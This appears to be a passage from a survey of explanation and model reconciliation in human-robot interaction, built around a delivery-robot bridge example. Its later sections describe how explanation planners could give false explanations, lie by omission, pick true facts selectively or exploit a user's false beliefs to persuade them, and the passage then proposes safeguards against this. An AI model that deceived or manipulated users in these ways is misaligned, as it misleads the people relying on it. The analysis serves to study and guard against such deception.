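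The score of 0.935 is hard to judge without knowing how often people marked steps as puzzling. If they rarely did, a model that predicted "understandable" every time could also score well. All participants had read the same facts and taken the same preliminary test, so the study shows that similar people react similarly. For mixed users, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest training a model for each group and inferring a new user's group from their reactions. The robot would again have a probability distribution, but over types of user.

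A robot with no earlier users can still respond when a user suggests a specific alternative to its plan. If the user asks why the robot did not take the bridge, the robot can assume that the user knows only a simplified version of the task and reveal just the facts that rule out the bridge. According to Sreedharan and colleagues, this works even if the user knows more than the robot assumes. But if the user has false beliefs about the robot's plan, the robot also has to answer questions about the steps that look wrong to the user.

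### Length, robustness and conflict

Suppose another user of the delivery robot questions the detour, and the robot considers three candidate models:

- With probability 0.5, the user hasn't heard that the bridge is closed and needs to hear about the closure.
- With probability 0.3, the user knows about the closure but believes a notice that the bridge has reopened. They need to hear that the notice is out of date.
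- With probability 0.2, the user knows that the bridge is closed but thinks that roadworks block the detour. They need to hear that the roadworks have finished.

Each message costs 1, and leaving the user unconvinced costs $K$. The last two columns show the expected total cost for two values of $K$.

| Messages | Robustness | Chance of contradicting a belief | Cost if $K = 4$ | Cost if $K = 10$ |
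|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Closure | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3 | 6 |
| Closure and notice | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 4 |
| Closure, notice and roadworks | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |

When $K$ is 4, the robot should leave the roadworks out of its explanation and accept a robustness of 0.8. When $K$ is 10, the conformant explanation is best, although two of its three messages are unnecessary for any given user. In general, another message is worth adding if it makes the explanation work for additional candidate models whose total probability, multiplied by $K$, exceeds the message's cost.

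Contradicting the user can carry its own penalty. A user who believes in the reopening already disagrees with the message about the closure, so explaining that the notice is out of date adds no new conflict. The message about the roadworks does add conflict, so if the penalty is 2, $K$ has to exceed 7 instead of 5 before the robot should include that message.

The robot can also change the plan. Sreedharan and colleagues add the costs of the plan and the explanation to a penalty for whatever still looks wrong to the user, and choose the combination with the lowest total. In one rescue example, the robot's best route needs two messages to explain it. A route through rubble has a higher travel cost but looks less strange to the commander. If the cost of each message is high enough, the robot should take the rubble route without explanation.

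A long explanation is easier to take in if the robot gives it in parts as it carries out its plan. In *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019) split explanations this way. One version explains everything up to the current step, while another explains only the next action. But a later part can make an earlier step look wrong again. The first version can avoid this by searching backwards from the robot's model for changes that leave the earlier steps intact. This is slow, so they use a faster forward search that backtracks when a conflict appears.

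### When to ask first

An open question, such as "What makes you doubt the detour?", would let the delivery robot identify the right candidate and send one message. If the question counts as $q$ messages, the total is $q + 1$. When $K$ is 10, this is better than sending all three messages if $q$ is below 2. When $K$ is 4, $q$ must be below 1.8.

The robot could also give one message at a time, starting with the most probable candidate, and stop as soon as the user is satisfied. This takes 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7 messages on average, so asking first is better only if the question counts as less than 0.7 messages ($q < 0.7$). An agent that can hold a conversation should therefore compare asking first with this strategy as well as with a long explanation. On average, 0.7 of the robot's messages are unsuccessful. If these annoy the user, and each one counts as an extra message, asking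 first is better whenever $q$ is below 1.4.

Asking is less useful when the robot is already fairly sure. If the three probabilities were 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, sending only the message about the closure would have an expected cost of 1.5 with $K = 10$, so a question would have to cost less than 0.5 to be worth asking. Unreliable answers also make asking less useful. If one answer in ten leads to the wrong message and the robot can't try again, asking has an expected cost of $q + 2$ in the original case, so $q$ has to be below 1 for asking to cost less than sending all three messages.

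### Tests with people and the missing link

Researchers have tested these methods mostly on computers. Sreedharan and colleagues compared conformant and conditional explanations in three standard planning domains, measuring the agent's computing effort and the amount of communication. They also demonstrated the explanations on a robot. Vasileiou and colleagues used only artificial human models. The warehouse study involved people, but it tested whether a model could predict their reactions, not whether explanations chosen with that model satisfied new users. Zakershahrak and colleagues had people try explanations spread over a simulated rover's journey. Participants preferred these explanations to the alternatives and found them less mentally demanding, but the researchers gave the robot its model of the user in advance.

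Learning a human model and using it to choose explanations have therefore remained largely separate. Vasileiou and colleagues leave learning the user's belief base to future work, while Tang and colleagues learn a distribution that their assistant never uses to decide what to say. The two are easy to connect when the vocabulary is small, because the robot can condition the learned distribution on each possible message, as in the bridge example. A larger task would need a compact belief base that reproduces the learned probabilities.

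A good ranking score in the Luminara Gardens studies would not alone justify this step, because the choice of explanation can depend on the proportions among worlds that the user considers unlikely. The probability of 0.78 after the message about the notice depends only on four worlds with a total probability of 0.06 before the message. If the distribution gave those four worlds equal probabilities, the same message would raise $d$ only to 0.5, and the user's two most probable worlds would not change. Before relying on its estimate, the robot could ask the user, "If the notice turned out to be out of date, how likely is it that the detour would be the best route?"

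## Deciding whose model should change

So far the robot has chosen its messages on the assumption that it is right about the bridge. Vasileiou and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that the agent explains from its own perspective, so it can reasonably treat its own model as accurate. The robot can therefore argue for the detour in good faith, but this doesn't give the user a reason to agree, because the robot's map may be out of date.

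### When the user is right about the notice

When the robot's own map is wrong, a more accurate human model makes the robot better at talking the user out of a true belief. Suppose the bridge reopened at noon, the notice is in force, and the robot's map dates from the morning. The dialogue goes as before. A robot with a poor human model might just repeat that the bridge is closed, and the user would probably keep their true belief and override the detour. A robot with the better human model says instead that the notice does not apply. If the user accepts this, the probability that they think the detour is best rises from 0.088 to 0.78.

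How often this happens depends on the robot's accuracy when it and the user disagree, which can be much lower than its overall accuracy. Suppose the robot is right about whether a bridge is open on 95 per cent of deliveries and the user on 80 per cent, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 deliveries they disagree 230 times. The robot is right in 190 of these and the user in 40, so the robot's accuracy falls to 83 per cent in the cases where it has something to explain.

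If the robot's explanations convince 30 per cent of the users who disagree, they correct 57 false beliefs and replace 12 true ones. If they convince 90 per cent, they correct 171 and replace 36. The more convincing robot does more good overall, but it also misleads three times as many people. If the users have just driven past the bridge and are also right 95 per cent of the time, each side is right in half of the disagreements, and more convincing explanations bring no net gain.

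Tang and colleagues' method has no step that would detect the robot's mistake. The user's argument changes the robot's estimate of the user but not the robot's own planning model. The robot can conclude that the user gives A2 a probability of 0.9 without becoming any less sure that the bridge is closed.

### Letting either side correct the other

Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, drop the assumption that one side starts with the correct model. They note that earlier methods usually run in one direction: either an expert person teaches the robot, or an expert robot coaches the person. In their framework, the human and the robot each start with a set of facts about the task, the surroundings, and both sides' abilities and preferences. Each also has expectations about what the other will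 do. The aim is to find explanations, from either side, that minimise

$$d(\pi^{H(R)}, \pi^R) + d(\pi^{R(H)}, \pi^H)$$

Here $\pi^R$ is how the robot will act, $\pi^{H(R)}$ is how the human expects it to act, and the function $d$ measures the distance between them. The second term is the distance between how the human will act and how the robot expects the human to act. Reconciliation is complete when both distances are below a small threshold.

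The procedure has four steps:

1. The human interrupts, or the robot notices that the human has done something it did not predict. In the second case, the robot says what it expected and what it saw, and asks the human to explain the difference.
2. A language model reads the human's words and decides whether the robot or the human is missing information, and which facts would fill the gap.
3. If the robot is missing a fact, a second language model rewrites its planning model to include it, and the robot says what it has changed. If the human is missing a fact, the robot states it.
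4. The human restates what the robot has said, to confirm that they understood.

In the bridge example, the robot would ask why the user dragged the route back over the bridge. If the user mentioned the notice, the language model could add it to the robot's facts, and the planner might then choose the bridge.

Moorman and colleagues have only proposed an evaluation. A participant and a robot would organise a dinner party together, from picking a dish to loading the dishwasher, and the researchers would count the facts on which their two models differed after each exchange. They would also compare the participant's final model with the truth, which they define as all the facts that either the participant or the robot received at the start.

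That definition works because the proposed study covers only models that are correct but incomplete. When nobody holds a false belief, adding facts can't do any harm. The bridge dispute is harder because one side has to give up a belief, and the formula can't be used to determine which, since it only measures agreement. If the robot persuades the user to disregard the notice, both sides predict each other perfectly and the total is zero, the same as if the robot had updated its map. In practice, the language model in step 2 decides who is wrong, but it has no independent information about the bridge.

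### An assistive robot that accepts corrections

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, published in January 2026, describes a working system for a robot arm on a wheelchair. As mentioned earlier, it keeps no explicit model of the user's beliefs. Instead, it infers the mismatch from a question such as "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?" A language model picks out the action and the object, then searches the robot's own records in a fixed order:

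- Is this kind of object in the robot's database? If not, the robot says that it doesn't know the object.
- Is the action in fact available? If so, the robot says that it can do it.
- Has the robot located such an object in the room? If not, it says so.
- Is a precondition blocking the action? If so, the robot names it. Otherwise it says that it has not learned the action.

The user can then accept the explanation or contradict it. If the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the system overwrites the robot's record. If the dispute is about a missing object, the same model, which can also interpret images, checks the camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails, the system accepts the user's claim and adds the object. Users cannot teach the robot new kinds of object or new skills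 this way, because adding those usually requires an expert.

The researchers tried the system on the real robot in two short sequences, and it answered every question correctly. They also ran 40 recorded situations three times each on a simulated copy of the robot.

| Task | Situations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Explain that the robot has not located an object | 13 | 100% |
| Explain which precondition is missing | 11 | 78.8% |
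| Suggest how to recover a missing object | 16 | 78.1% |

Some errors came from odd names in the robot's records. The robot stored a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes mistook for a bag. A dictionary of such names raised the accuracy for preconditions to 92.4 per cent. This figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers added the dictionary after inspecting the failures and tested it on the same 11 situations. One of the researchers and the language model graded the answers, and their grades agreed closely. No users have evaluated the system yet, and the researchers did not test what happens when a user's correction is wrong.

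For a disputed precondition, the system in effect stops assuming that the robot is right and assumes that the user is. This is sensible in a kitchen, where the user can see the drawer and the robot's perception often fails, but it would be a poor rule for the bridge, which neither the user nor the robot can see. It would be better there to compare their sources, since a notice from this afternoon should normally override a map from this morning, whoever brings it up.

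When the user and the robot disagree about preferences, such as how much a delay matters, the robot's cost function should change, because the user is the authority on what they want.

### Explanation, persuasion and deception

A robot that is wrong about the bridge misleads the user by accident, but the same methods would also let it do so on purpose. Chakraborti and colleagues required every explanation to agree with the robot's own model, and noted that without this rule the planner could deliberately give false explanations. Dropping the rule gives the planner more explanations to choose from, some of which may be shorter, so a planner that looks for the shortest explanation may choose a false one.

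*Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) gives an example from a search-and-rescue team. Rubble blocks several places in a building, so a team member takes a roundabout route. To explain the route truthfully, the team member has to list all the blockages, but could also explain it by falsely saying that one particular door is blocked.

They put this and other scenarios to 147 people online. Opinion split into two camps, with relatively few people in between. About 60 per cent approved of the false explanation when the teammate receiving it was a robot. When the teammate was human, the approval disappeared once participants learned that the teammate would find out. Participants either took the role of the deceiver or judged a robot deceiving someone else. None judged the lie as the person receiving it, which is the position a robot's user would be in.

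Methods that learn from users' reactions are at even greater risk of giving false explanations. In their 2019 paper on reconciliation without an explicit human model, Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not require its messages to be true. It selects whichever messages make the robot's behaviour seem understandable, and they see "troubling similarities" between the mechanisms for useful explanations and for lies.

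The robot can also mislead without sending a message, by choosing a plan that matches what the user expects, as in the rubble route that needed no explanation. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI* (2021) describes this as a possible lie by omission, because the plan leaves the user's false beliefs in place. The paper also says that the user cannot tell whether the agent's behaviour is leading them to true or false conclusions.

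Other researchers openly build user models for persuasion. Hunter and his co-authors work on what they call automated persuasion systems, which try to get a user to accept a goal the designer has set, such as joining a programme to stop smoking. Hadoux and colleagues cite research suggesting that patients may be more truthful with an artificial agent than with a human specialist. That truthfulness would help a health adviser, but also anyone who wanted to exploit what the patient says. The first next step that Tang and colleagues name for Persona is to use the learned human models to generate more persuasive arguments.

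### How persuasive AI systems already are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the studies of attitudes, participants rated a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved them a further 4.6 points. Among participants who opposed the policy at first, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

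Most of the advantage seems to come from the amount of information. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across 13 groups of conversations, the total number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt their partner had made things up.

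Among people who answered again after five to ten months, the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. But this fading offers little protection against a delivery robot, which needs to convince its user only for the next few minutes. The study shows that users can't be relied on to filter out false claims themselves, but it did not test how much an explicit model of the listener's beliefs would add.

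### True content and selective truth

Persuasion also has good uses. A doctor who knows that a drug is dangerous with alcohol should try to convince the patient of this, and a robot that has seen a bridge collapse should do more than list the considerations on both sides. Persuasion also arguably does limited harm as long as everything the agent says is true.

The first point is right, but it covers fewer cases than it seems to. Someone who signs up for a programme to stop smoking has chosen the goal, but a user who asks why the robot took a detour hasn't agreed to let it change their mind by whatever means work. Even in an emergency, the robot often doesn't need to persuade the user before refusing to cross the bridge.

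The second point fails when the agent chooses which true information to share. Suppose the robot has six genuine reports about the bridge. Three are each twice as likely if the bridge is closed, and the other three are each twice as likely if it is open. The reports cancel out, so a user who starts 50 per cent sure that the bridge is closed should stay at 50 per cent after hearing all six. If the robot passes on only the first three, the odds become 8 to 1 and the user becomes 89 per cent sure that the bridge is closed. The user could correct for this only by knowing how the robot selected the reports.

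A detailed human model makes the problem worse because the robot can also exploit the user's mistakes. Suppose the user wrongly thinks that notices on the council's website are always out of date. If the robot truthfully says that the reopening notice is on the website, the user will falsely conclude that the notice is out of date. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues concede that even an ordinary minimal explanation might count as a lie by omission, since it may rely on the user's false beliefs to stay short.

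Medicine has dealt with the same issue. Chakraborti and Kambhampati describe Chester v Afshar, a 2004 British case that held a surgeon liable for not mentioning a 1 to 2 per cent risk of paralysis. The patient did not have to prove that she would have refused the operation. They also note that support for deceiving patients has declined among both doctors and patients. Doctors who still withhold information traditionally justify it as a way to help the patient recover their independence, which is generally not the purpose of a person's relationship with a machine.

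### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is for the agent to say only what it believes. If the agent has a formal knowledge base, a program can enforce this by rejecting any message that does not follow from that knowledge base. A language model that writes its own sentences needs a separate check on each claim. The rule prevents deliberate falsehoods, but the agent can still make honest mistakes or leave out relevant facts.

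The minimally monotonic explanation from the Fetch example suggests a stronger rule. The agent should give an explanation only if it would still hold after the user learned everything else the agent knows. The three reports of a closed bridge fail this test because the other three reports would cancel them out. The remark about the council's website also fails if the robot knows that the site is up to date. The agent can still keep explanations short by leaving out facts that make no difference. But applying the rule may take a lot of computation, and the agent can't use it to detect errors in its own model.

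Users should also be able to see and correct the robot's model of them. A list of eight probabilities would mean little to most people, but the robot could say, "I think you accept that the bridge was closed this morning, but believe it has reopened. Is that right?" Users are the best judges of what they believe, and their corrections would catch mistranslated arguments and badly chosen curve parameters. Seeing the estimate also shows users why the robot picked a particular argument, which makes it harder for the robot to exploit a user's weakness unnoticed. However, checking the estimate adds a turn to the conversation, and some users may dislike finding out how closely the robot has been modelling them.

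The robot should treat a user's disagreement as evidence about its own model, rather than ignore the objection or overwrite its records with it. Suppose the robot is 95 per cent sure that a bridge is closed, so the odds are 19 to 1. If users mention a reopening notice 30 times as often when a bridge has reopened as when it is still closed, the odds become 19 to 30 and the robot's confidence falls to 39 per cent. It should then check the notice before arguing. A vague complaint that the route looks long might be only twice as common when the bridge is open, and would leave the robot 90 per cent sure. A designer could estimate these ratios from earlier disputes in which the truth later came out. After persuading a user, the robot must not count their agreement as confirmation, because it may only reflect the robot's own argument.

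Designers should measure understanding as well as agreement. Suppose two robots each face the 230 disagreements from the earlier example. Robot A convinces 90 per cent of users when it is right and 85 per cent when it is wrong. Robot B explains its sources and how old they are, so it convinces 80 per cent when it is right but only 20 per cent when it is wrong.

| | Users who agree with the robot | Users who end up with a true belief |
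|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 205 of 230 | 177 of 230 |
| Robot B | 160 of 230 | 184 of 230 |

Robot A would score higher on a test of agreement, although Robot B leaves more people with true beliefs. To detect this difference, a study has to include cases where the robot is wrong. It should also ask questions with checkable answers, such as what the robot's decision depends on and what would change it. Asking people whether they learned something is not enough, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with people feeling they had learned a lot as accurate claims were.
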